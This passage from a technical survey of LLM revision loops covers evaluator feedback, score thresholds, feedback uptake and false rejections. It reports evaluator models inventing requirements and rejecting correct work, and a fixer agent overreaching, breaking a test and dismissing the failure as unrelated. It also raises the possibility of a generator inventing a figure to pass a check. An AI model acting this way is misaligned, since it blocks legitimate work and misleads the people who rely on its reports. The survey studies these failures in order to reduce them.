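| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each added detail helped both models. The small model gained most from the last step, which suggests that it could often understand a defect but not work out how to repair it. The larger model removed most errors without feedback, so it had less to gain. A real evaluator would probably help less, because the model that wrote this feedback had planted the error itself and did not have to find it.

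Don-Yehiya and colleagues also collected 1,000 cases in which users of real chatbots had complained about an answer. Feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These gains are less certain because the checking model agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). The checker also judged whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which gave an advantage to a model that had read the complaint.

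Detailed feedback is not enough if the critic doesn't know the standard. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 30 tasks each from a benchmark of specialist knowledge, with up to five attempts per task. They took the criteria that the first attempt had failed and measured how many of these the best later attempt met.

| What the model received between attempts | Failed criteria repaired |
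|---|---|
| Nothing, with a fresh start each time | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a notice that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model that had not seen the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

A written critique without the rubric worked no better than starting again, and access to the rubric doubled the repair rate. The same rubric determined the final grade, so part of the improvement came from learning what the test contained. That is legitimate in a revision loop if the rubric captures what the user wants, but the result can't show that the answers improved in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

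Two other studies from 2026 compared detailed critiques with a plain request to do better. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) had a small open model build 600 websites. When the model refined its code without a critic, the average score rose by 1.5%. When one model criticized a screenshot of the page and another turned those comments into advice about the code, one round raised the score by 6.2%. The critics also added new information, since the unaided model never saw its page, and the round with critics used about twice as many tokens.

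In *DeepInstructor* (Pei, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini revised research ideas for three rounds. With the instruction "Please improve your idea", the average score rose by 0.068. With comments on novelty, significance and feasibility, drawn from a database of peer reviews, it rose by 0.121. The second gain is nearly twice the first, but both are tiny if, as seems likely, they are on the ten-point scale used elsewhere in the study. The stronger GPT-4o gained 0.203 from the detailed comments. There was no run of GPT-4o with the plain instruction, so it is unclear how much of its advantage over GPT-4o-mini came from using the comments better.

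Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, ran a larger test with newer models. Seven models each wrote complete projects, with code, analysis and a short paper, and graded projects against a 26-item rubric. In 147 runs, the writer revised its project twice, using the grader's score and comment on every item and a report on whether the code ran. For comparison, writers also revised the same first drafts with the same limits on time and tool use but no feedback. Models other than the writer scored the final projects at 73% with feedback and 65% without.

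Most of that difference came from weaker writers. Without Claude Haiku 4.5, which benefited greatly, the averages were 78% with feedback and 74% without it. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, reached 87% with feedback and 78% without it, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94% and 93%. Strong models can apparently find many of the defects themselves when they look again.

For the same reason, a bare verdict is sometimes enough. Yen and colleagues found that, on two coding benchmarks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its program had failed raised its success rate by 17 to 26 points over five independent attempts. Sonnet could work out why the program had failed. The same notice changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, the gain averaged only about one point, presumably because a model can't deduce an unstated requirement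 by rereading its answer. Feedback is therefore most useful when it contains something the generator would not have found alone, such as an unfamiliar criterion or a test result.

### What scores are for

A program can't easily decide from a paragraph of criticism whether to run another round, so a loop needs a simpler signal to stop, such as a score that reaches a threshold or a pass on every criterion. The algorithm by Madaan and colleagues could extract a numerical stop score from the feedback.

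The meaning of a score threshold depends on the evaluator. When Alexander had all seven graders mark the same first drafts, the most generous grader's average mark for a writer's work was 28 percentage points higher than the strictest grader's. A loop that stops at 80% could therefore end at once with one evaluator and run to the iteration limit with another. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a perfect score to 51% of the projects it graded, which left the writer with little to act on. A pass on every required criterion is a safer stopping condition than a total score, because work can fail one essential criterion and still get a high total.

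Graders agreed much more about the order of the drafts. With Haiku 4.5 left out, the correlations between the other six graders' marks ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. This supports using scores to compare drafts, which a loop has to do because a revision can make the work worse. Madaan and colleagues found that improving one quality of an acronym could spoil another, so they scored each quality separately and used those scores to select the output. In Sansford and colleagues' website experiment, the average gain after the third round was 8.7%, but keeping the highest-scoring version of each site raised it to 17.8%. Some of this increase is probably luck, because the same evaluator chose the versions and measured the improvement, so a version with an accidentally high score counted as a better site.

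Comparing drafts on overall quality can also discard a real repair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at pairs of revised answers in which only the one written with feedback had removed the error. For the planted errors and the larger model, a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of pairs. In the rest, it chose the faulty answer or called a tie. The judge seemed to give too much weight to style, while the feedback had mainly changed the content. If the evaluator has named a defect, the program should first check whether the new draft repairs it, then compare overall quality.

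Scoring each criterion separately helps. Sansford and colleagues compared a judge that gave one overall score with one that scored the visual result, the appearance, the function of the code and its quality separately, then averaged the four. On 200 pairs of websites with a clear human preference, the first judge matched that preference 48.5% of the time and the second 69.5%. The rate of outright disagreement hardly changed, at 23% and 22%, and almost all the improvement came from pairs that the single score had left tied.

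Scores can also track progress, as long as small changes are given little weight. In Alexander's experiment, when the same grader marked the same final project three times, the marks differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. About half (51%) of the score changes between the second and third drafts were smaller than the grader's own variation. A rise from 82% to 84% may therefore not reflect any improvement. Several graders or repeated marks would give a better estimate.

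An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Over three rounds in the website experiment, the small model's score for meeting the visual requirements rose by 16.8% while its score for code quality fell by 3.2%. Some faults do not affect the score. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a finished project that had scored well, and only the use of simulated data changed the score substantially.

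Changing how an evaluator arrives at a score may improve the score. Pei and colleagues found that models asked directly for a score tended to bunch their marks together. Their system first writes a comment, then uses a separate prompt to turn the comment into a number. *iRULER* (2026), a writing assistant, calculates its overall score as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. In one example, a text receives 3 each for clarity, engagement and fit with the brand, and 2 for creativity. The writer can see that creativity is weakest but still needs to know how to improve it, so the tool proposes edits and gives a reason for each.

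There is less evidence on what happens when a number is the only feedback. *APRES* (2026), a system that revises research papers, reached higher final scores when a rubric guided the revision than when numerical predictions of a paper's impact did. However, the final scores also came from a rubric, which may have favored papers revised with one.

The evidence favors using each signal for a different purpose. The generator should receive named defects. The program should use the verdict on each criterion to decide when to stop, and the score on each criterion to compare drafts and see whether the rounds are still improving them. Showing the generator a score as well does no harm, but it should not replace an explanation.

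### When good feedback goes unused

Clear feedback improves the work only if the generator uses it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so under conditions much more favorable than those of an ordinary loop. A solver answered questions from nine sets, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science, trivia and multiplication of five-digit numbers. After a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver could see all its earlier attempts and had up to ten tries.

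The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Most improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then leveled off. None reached the accuracy they would have had if they had used all the feedback. The best models remained 15 to 25% below that level on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, the science exam.

Models did better with more detailed feedback. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with detailed feedback, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But models also failed to make good use of even simple feedback. On multiple-choice questions, a solver could find the answer by eliminating each rejected option, yet models often returned to the same one or two choices over many rounds.

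Jiang and colleagues then had a model classify the questions that the two Claude models still got wrong after ten tries. On a sample, its labels matched those of human annotators 96% of the time. Across four of the question sets, the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback accounted for between 62.8% and 100% of these remaining errors. Most of the rest were due to poor feedback. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 100% recorded there represents a small number of errors.

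The search for a cause produced mostly negative results. Neither confidence in the first answer, the popularity of the subject nor the number of reasoning steps predicted resistance. Different models were stuck on different questions. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, did little by itself. It worked better to generate 25 answers, discard any that matched an earlier wrong one and choose among the rest, but this did not close the gap.

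"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these failures. A solver can accept feedback that its third step is wrong and still be unable to correct it, which is likely in a task such as multiplication under an unfamiliar number system. Many defects in a report, however, require only an ordinary edit. In the bus example, the generator has to copy two figures from a table, so the results of *Feedback Friction* probably exaggerate the difficulty of such work.

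Later studies are more encouraging but still find the problem. *RefineBench* (2025) used checklists to grade answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Most models improved little over five turns of refining their answers alone, but considerably when they received feedback. Reasoning models working alone kept correcting aspects they had already addressed, which is a good reason for an evaluator to point out the ones they missed.

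Yen and colleagues had a model check 842 revisions against the feedback that prompted them. It rated 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. In one case, the task was to advise on side jobs and decline unrelated questions, and a user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant. The feedback was that GPT-5.2 should have declined to answer, but each revision continued the argument and changed only the recommended side job. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

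On coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the program that had just failed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never resubmitted a failed program unchanged. Even a revision that used all the feedback could fail, because it could break a criterion that the previous draft had met. This happened most on tasks with several criteria, and most revision loops involve such tasks.

The writers in the study by Alexander acted on feedback more often than this, at least by the crude measure of whether they changed a relevant file. They did so for 76% of the 3,564 rubric items on which they received less than full marks. In those cases, the score for the item rose only 47% of the time and fell 6% of the time.

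Small models may also repeat mistakes that they are shown. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models that call external tools. After a failed call and its error message appeared in the transcript, the models repeated the call word for word on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the failed call itself and little from the error message. An evaluator that quotes a faulty sentence might likewise encourage a small generator to copy it, but the experiment did not cover written revisions.

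The generator may need its earlier drafts despite this risk. When Yen and colleagues replaced the previous attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on a medical benchmark and by 6 to 7 points on two others, though it barely changed on coding tasks. The summaries may have lost details that the generator needed to understand the feedback.

### Writing a rubric that produces usable feedback

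An evaluator can name the criterion that a draft breaks only if the rubric states it clearly. Nowicki and Bhat warn that evaluators tend to approve everything by default, largely, they say, because of how the rubric is worded. If the rubric only requires that a brief "covers demand charges", the evaluator can pass a brief because it has a paragraph on the subject. Their own rubric required a figure instead, and they recommend that a rubric always be more specific than the task.

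Each criterion should also state what evidence the evaluator must produce before passing the work, such as a page it opened, a formula it traced or a line number in a file. If the work fails, the same evidence can go into the feedback. Describing what counts as proof is better than prescribing a command, because if the command is unavailable, the check may never run without anyone noticing. The rubric should also rule out likely shortcuts. Nowicki and Bhat forbade the evaluator to confirm a quotation from a copy of the cited page, because the generator could otherwise replace a dead link with an unreliable repost and pass.

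They also prescribe the layout of the feedback: one line with the totals, then one bullet for each failure with what is wrong and what to do. A stricter layout could require every part of actionable feedback. For the bus report it might look like this:

```
Criteria met: 6 of 7

Failure 1
Location:  paragraph 3, first sentence
Criterion: 4, figures and dates for every claimed change
Evidence:  passenger table, 1,900 trips a day in March 2025
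           and 2,600 in March 2026
Repair:    the sentence gives both figures with their dates
```

The program reads the first line, and the generator uses the rest. The program can easily detect blank fields and ask the evaluator to try again before it sends incomplete feedback. Evaluators do not always follow format instructions. In the log of the charging brief, the comments appear as a paragraph although the rubric called for bullets. Alexander asked graders to repeat any evaluation that was unreadable or left an item unmarked. Haiku 4.5 had to repeat 49 of its roughly 600 evaluations, while three other models never had to repeat any. Every repeated evaluation eventually produced a usable grade.

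A developer who struggles to write criteria can start from a good example of the finished work. Nowicki and Bhat suggest asking a model what makes the example good and turning its analysis into a rubric. The rubric should also list the issues the evaluator should ignore.

Another option is to generate a new rubric for every answer. Du and colleagues compared such rubrics with a fixed nine-item checklist on 240 answers. On a five-point scale, human raters gave the tailored rubrics 3.97 for relevance and the checklist 3.33. The gap was smaller for coverage of the important faults, at 4.24 against 4.03. In a revision loop, however, each new draft would be scored against a different rubric, so its score would not be comparable with the last one. A developer can avoid this by writing one rubric for the task and keeping it fixed while the generator revises.

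## Evaluators that reject good work

Feedback can include a location, a criterion, evidence and a repair and still be wrong, because the defect doesn't exist. The evaluator may then send back work that it should have approved. A verdict has four possible outcomes:

| | The work meets the criteria | The work does not meet the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator approves it** | Correct approval | False approval |
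| **The evaluator sends it back** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

Two rates measure how often an evaluator makes each mistake:

$$\text{false-rejection rate} = \frac{\text{good drafts sent back}}{\text{all good drafts}} \qquad \text{false-approval rate} = \frac{\text{bad drafts approved}}{\text{all bad drafts}}$$

Overall accuracy can hide both false rejections and false approvals. If nine drafts in ten are bad, an evaluator that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, but its false-rejection rate is 100%. The term for a false rejection also varies between papers. It is a "false negative" where a correct program is the positive result, and a "false positive" where a defective program is.

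Most loops require the work to pass every criterion, so small error rates on single criteria add up. If an evaluator wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a draft meets, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about a third of perfect drafts on a 20-item rubric.

### High standards and perfectionism

An evaluator that sends a lot of work back may have a high standard and make few false approvals, or it may be a perfectionist that makes many false rejections. A developer can't tell which from the number of rejections alone, and has to test the evaluator on work known to be good as well as work known to be bad.

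Making an evaluator stricter often reduces false approvals but adds false rejections, and it can add more errors than it removes. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared several verifiers with human judgments, criterion by criterion. Using GPT-5.4 in a verifier called Gandalf removed about 78 false approvals per pass through the test set and added about 44 false rejections. In another verifier, Archipelago, the same model removed about 27 false approvals and added about 238 false rejections.

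Some evaluators are too lenient, as the earlier results on self-preference showed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, concludes that those based on language models tend to accept too much. One of them made 33.6% false approvals and 16.2% false rejections on a set of math problems. An exception in the review, AceMath-7B-RM, approved only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

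### Overcorrection in code review

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, published in March, tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to decide whether a program met a written requirement without running it. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program. On HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks, the rates changed as follows between the first prompt and the third:

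| Reviewer | False rejections | False approvals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% |

All five models became stricter. For GPT-4o, the longer prompt prevented 4 false approvals and caused 77 more false rejections.

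All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so a written explanation came too late to improve the judgment. The request for a fix may have suggested to the models that something needed fixing. Jin and Chen also sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed a nonexistent fault in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In 14.1%, the model relied on a requirement that the task did not contain, in 13.2% it wrongly claimed a boundary error, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling the reviewers to be less fussy about style would not have helped much.

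These results seem to count against feedback that explains a defect and proposes a repair, which helped generators in the experiments on feedback. But a replication in November found a much smaller effect. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave the same programs and prompts to six newer models and also found that many of the programs labeled correct were not. The largest benchmark, MBPP, had 533 pairs of programs but only 91 distinct requirements, so one mislabeled program could count against a reviewer many times. Its test files also defined checks but never ran them. After an audit with better tests, Farrag found defects in 79 more programs that the audit had passed. Some rejections counted as false were therefore correct.

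Under the longest prompt, with the original labels and scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% for the models in the original study. On the audited programs, asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections by 5.4 percentage points. After Farrag also corrected the labels of the 79 programs, the false rejection rate was 3.7% when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. False approvals were about 1% with either prompt.

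When reviewers using the longer prompt correctly rejected a buggy program, their proposed fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time. Farrag estimates that, among 100 submissions of which 10 are buggy, this prompt would add about two false rejections and provide about nine working fixes. For current models and short programs, the fixes seem worth the extra false rejections. Neither study tested long reports or large codebases, which give a reviewer more places to imagine a defect.

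### Hardware reviewers

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, also from November, studied reviews of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 designs, each with one correct and one buggy module, and Mahmud used simulations to confirm which was which. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models. Twelve models reviewed one module at a time against its specification. Eleven of them approved at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but their false-rejection rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. These five show the range:

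| Reviewer | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 had the same false-approval rate, but GPT-5.4 rejected 16 times as many correct modules. An evaluator can therefore hold a high standard without rejecting so much correct work. Together, all 12 models made 325 false rejections and 59 false approvals.

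Mahmud found three common causes of false rejection. Reviewers misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements, such as for timing or how a circuit resets, or objected to legal features of a newer version of the language. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash reported 98% confidence that a multiplication circuit would cut its results to four bits, although under Verilog's rules they have eight. All 12 reviewers rejected one supposedly correct reference module, but they had read the specification accurately and the module contradicted it.

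Asking the same model again did not help. When Mahmud used the majority of five verdicts from each of three models, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. On 93% to 94% of the modules, all five verdicts agreed, so the errors were systematic. A new evaluator with the same weights and prompt will probably repeat a false objection in the next round, which can keep a loop running after the work is good enough.

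An evaluator can also be right to reject work but give the wrong reason. Mahmud had models check the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections, and a person reviewed those the models judged false. The explanations named the real defect 94% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed a legal construct elsewhere and never mentioned the reset. In a revision loop, the generator would have changed the legal construct and left the reset broken.

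Developers who test an evaluator with planted errors may also underestimate how often it approves flawed work. On 42 designs that had both real and artificial bugs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones.

### What a false objection costs

In their advice on writing rubrics, Nowicki and Bhat argue that a grader is safer too strict than too lenient. "A grader that's too strict costs you an extra loop", they write, while a lenient one ends the loop with a bad draft. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* describes a similar imbalance in training and benchmarking, where a false rejection withholds credit from good work but does not reward bad work. In a revision loop, however, a rejection also prompts the generator to change the draft. The harm is limited to an extra round only if the generator leaves the good parts alone and the next evaluator approves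 the result.

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tracked what happened after each rejection. The generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems that had numerical answers and got 52 right. Three reviewers each judged all 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers. If a reviewer rejected a solution, the generator received the criticism and could revise once.

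| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another family | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The same-model reviewer found the most errors but wrongly rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers. Many earlier studies found the opposite, that models favor their own output. The improvement from 52% to 58% was not statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% was.

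In 15 of the 18 false rejections, the generator gave the same answer again despite the criticism. In the other three, it replaced its correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer to one of these three problems was 17. The reviewer objected that 17 sets of three points would not always produce 17 different circles, and it cited the nine-point circle, a real theorem about triangles, to argue that the number had to be smaller. The generator then changed its answer to 7.

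The damage was small because the generator tended to keep its answers despite objections. If it had acted on all 18 false objections and made each of those correct answers wrong, its final accuracy would have been 43%, lower than with no review. A generator that revised more readily would make better use of good feedback but would also be more vulnerable to bad feedback.

The balance also depends on how often the first draft is right. Self-review repaired 9 of the 48 wrong answers and spoiled 3 of the 52 right ones. If those proportions stayed the same, review would spoil more answers than it repaired once more than about 76% of first drafts were right. This estimate is rough because it depends on only three spoiled answers, and a stronger generator might react differently to review. Still, a team that upgrades its generator should measure false rejections again, because more of the drafts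 will be good ones that the evaluator can spoil.

The experiment has other weaknesses. To fit a provider's limits, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so a reviewer might have objected to a step because its justification had been cut. In addition, 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b ended early and counted as approvals, which lowered the share of errors it caught and may have made its false-rejection rate look lower than it was.

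A loop can be worth running even if its evaluator raises many false objections. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier checked the individual claims in medical answers and a correction step revised those it rejected. The first answers contained 284 hallucinations, and after correction 32 answers still had genuine errors. Yet fewer than half of the rejected claims were false, and the corrections introduced a third of the remaining errors.

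### When the fixer does too much

An accurate objection can also lead to damage. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (April 2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a trial with three agents that wrote a program, reviewed it and fixed the issues raised. Imbue used its own open-source tool, which it promotes in *Vet*, to review 15 solutions that already passed all their tests. The tool raised issues with eight of them. Six of the issues were requests for more tests, and the other two concerned possible errors. After the fixes, one of the 15 solutions was worse.

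A request for more tests may be reasonable, but the rubric determines whether it justifies rejection. If the rubric requires only a working program, rejecting one that works because it lacks tests is a false rejection.

Imbue blames the regression on overreach, meaning the fixer changed more than the reviewer asked for. In another case it describes, Claude Opus had correctly repaired how a web browser read color values, and the reviewer asked for tests. Claude Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. Sonnet noticed the failure but dismissed it as unrelated to its changes.

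In a separate comparison, long review comments made overreach worse. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it received the full comments and 19 when it received summaries, while Opus changed 11 and 9. On one task, the full comments led Sonnet to restructure eight files, and the program went from passing 16 of 17 tests to 8. With the summary, Sonnet fixed the reported issues in four lines and the program's test score did not change. The evaluator should therefore describe the defect precisely without including all of its reasoning, at least when the generator is a weaker model.

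Telling the fixer to address an issue only when it was confident in the repair eliminated Sonnet's severe regressions and made little difference to Opus. This instruction lets the fixer decline a false objection, but the fixer could also decline a valid one that is hard to fix. Imbue makes the reviewer, so it has an interest in finding fault with the fixer. One regression in 15 solutions is also too little data to estimate a rate. Still, the reviewer asked only for tests, so it is hard to blame for the broken color test.

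Nowicki and Bhat's claim therefore holds for most, but not all, of the false rejections in these experiments. An overly strict evaluator usually wastes a round and sometimes leads the generator to spoil a correct draft.

### Checking the objections

A developer can have a second model check each objection before the generator acts on it. This works better than asking for another verdict because the second model only has to examine one claim, rather than search the whole work for errors.

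Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied this idea when they trained a verifier for mathematical proofs. Their verifier read a proof, listed its problems and gave a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts had scored the same proofs. At first, the reward for the verifier's judgment depended only on how close its score $s'$ was to the expert score $s$:

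$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward doesn't depend on the list of problems. Suppose experts give a proof 0.5 because it omits a case. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but reports a division by zero that never occurs, receives the full reward. Training can therefore produce a verifier that predicts scores well but reports problems that don't exist.

To close this gap, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's analyses and used the ratings to train a second verifier, the meta-verifier. It checks whether each reported problem exists and whether the problems justify the score. Its rating became another factor in the reward:

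$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $R_{\text{format}}$ checks only that the response has the required layout. Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis that the meta-verifier rates at 0 gets zero reward even if its score is correct. With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate. The meta-verifier supplied the quality ratings, so part of the increase could have come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they were better.

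The unchanged accuracy also shows that this training doesn't by itself reduce false rejections. The original reward already penalized a verifier for giving a low score to a correct proof. The new term mainly addressed flawed proofs that the verifier marked down for the wrong reasons, as in the example of the hardware module with the faulty reset. Correcting those reasons matters in a revision loop because the generator uses them to revise its work.

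Shao and colleagues guarded against false rejections more directly when they later labeled new proofs automatically. The verifier analyzed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem, also several times. Such an analysis counted only if most of the checks confirmed it. A proof received a low score only if enough confirmed analyses supported that score, and it received full marks if the checks confirmed none of the reported problems. The remaining proofs went to experts or were left out. A revision loop could use the same rule and pass on only confirmed objections, but each round would need more model calls.

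The benchmark *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) also uses a meta-verifier, but gives it expert annotations of the proof's errors. The meta-verifier can then compare each reported error with the experts' list. This is useful for testing an evaluator in advance, but it can't be done for a new draft that no expert has examined.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, separated the two tasks completely. Their system, OSVerify, is meant for research problems where correct solutions are rare and losing one is a serious loss, so they designed it to reject as many wrong solutions as possible within a set limit on false rejections. One component divides a solution into smaller and smaller parts and proposes errors in each. Another examines each proposed error and labels it as not real, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects a solution only if it is confident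 enough that at least one error is substantial. The "minor" label would suit a case like Imbue's missing tests, where the objection is true but does not justify rejection.

On a set of competition problems, with gpt-oss-120b in both roles and a limit of 5% false rejections, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of the wrong solutions. A majority-style vote among repeated verdicts by the same model rejected 38.4%. Further training of the component that checks errors raised OSVerify's rate to 89.6%. Across the benchmarks and models, OSVerify without this training left human experts with 46% fewer wrong solutions to review than voting did. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using solutions whose correctness they already knew, so a developer would need labeled examples to get similar results. When they allowed no false rejections, the version without further training, using gpt-oss-120b, rejected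 none of the wrong solutions to the competition problems.

A simpler option is to have the evaluator label the severity of its own objections and ignore the minor ones, but this is a weak filter. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counted 771 true and 1,988 false findings by reviewers checking another model's work. The reviewers had labeled 70% of the true findings as critical or major, but also 55% of the false ones. Ignoring the minor findings would lose almost a third of the real errors and still leave about two false findings for every true one.

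### Running the proposed fix

For programs, the check can be a test instead of another opinion. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs written by GPT-4o. It then applies these rules:

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same | Approves the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
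| Passes | Fails | Approves the original, because the fix would break it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Asks the reviewer again, up to twice, and keeps the rejection if that settles nothing |

With the prompt that asked for an explanation and a fix, the filter reduced the average false-rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. False approvals rose slightly for most models because some buggy programs passed the tests. On MBPP, the false-rejection rate fell from 69.0% to 28.9%, but the benchmark's own checks never ran there, so only the comparison on the extra inputs could expose a difference. When Farrag reran the filter with newer models and working tests, it reversed about a third of the false rejections (62 of 195).

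The filter is only as reliable as its tests, and a developer with thorough tests could run them before asking for a review. The proposed fix adds a second program to compare with the first. If the two behave identically on every input, the reviewer's objection made no practical difference.

When work has no tests, an evaluator needs other evidence to support an objection. Jin and Chen suggest that a reviewer should cite the exact requirement that the program breaks and give an input on which it fails. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku rejected a function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It showed that the function, given 35 and 21, would call itself with 14 and 21 and then repeat that call forever. Anyone can check this objection by running the function. Actionable feedback on a report also lets readers check an objection, because it includes the criterion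 and the evidence.

### Reasons before the verdict

Another remedy is to have the evaluator give its reasons before its verdict. A language model writes its output in sequence, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot influence the verdict. In Mahmud's default format, the verdict came first, and in 15 responses the model then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, declared a circuit correct, worked through its logic and concluded that it was buggy. When Mahmud asked for the reasons first, all 15 verdicts were correct.

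The new prompt put the reasons before the verdict and added an instruction to trace the circuit step by step. Mahmud tested these changes separately on the three models that benefited most. The new order alone raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points. The instruction to trace the circuit lowered it by 1.3 points when the verdict still came first, although the answers became about three times as long. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by 13.2 points.

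Most of the improvement came from fewer false rejections, but some weaker models also began to miss more bugs:

| Reviewer | False rejections | False approvals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% → 19.3% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% → 18.4% | 2.6% → 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% → 15.8% | 3.5% → 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% → 28.9% | 26.3% → 36.0% |

Gemma became a better judge, while the other three changed partly by becoming more lenient. GPT-4.1 made 45 fewer false rejections and 8 more false approvals. That trade-off is good when half of the modules are correct, as they were here, but worse in a loop where first drafts are nearly always bad. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

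Nowicki and Bhat's feedback format opens with the totals, but an evaluator that does not reason before answering should list its findings first and the totals last.

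## Why some loops never finish

If the evaluator keeps sending the work back, a loop runs until it reaches its cap or, if it has none, until somebody stops it. A user of Replit, a service whose AI agents build apps, complained about this in a forum thread called *Agent is battling until eternity with the 'code reviewer'*. The user wrote that the agent kept adding functions that a simple app did not need, and that the process "Goes on forever unless I stop it", but did not say what the reviewer objected to. Such a loop has at least four possible causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

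### Four causes

A loop may never finish if its rubric contains a criterion that no accurate draft can meet. Suppose the rubric for a report on a new bus route asks for weekend passenger numbers, but the council counted passengers only on weekdays. A generator that accepts every objection will search the files again, rewrite the paragraph and fail again. It may eventually invent a number, and the evaluator might then approve the report. The generator should reply that the number does not exist, but it may never do so if it has been told to fix every fault.

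The evaluator's instructions can also rule out approval. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes a critique prompt that asks for exactly three flaws in every draft, so that the model cannot return an empty critique. This does no harm in that system because it revises once and stops. In a loop that ends only when the evaluator finds nothing wrong, the same prompt would make every draft fail.

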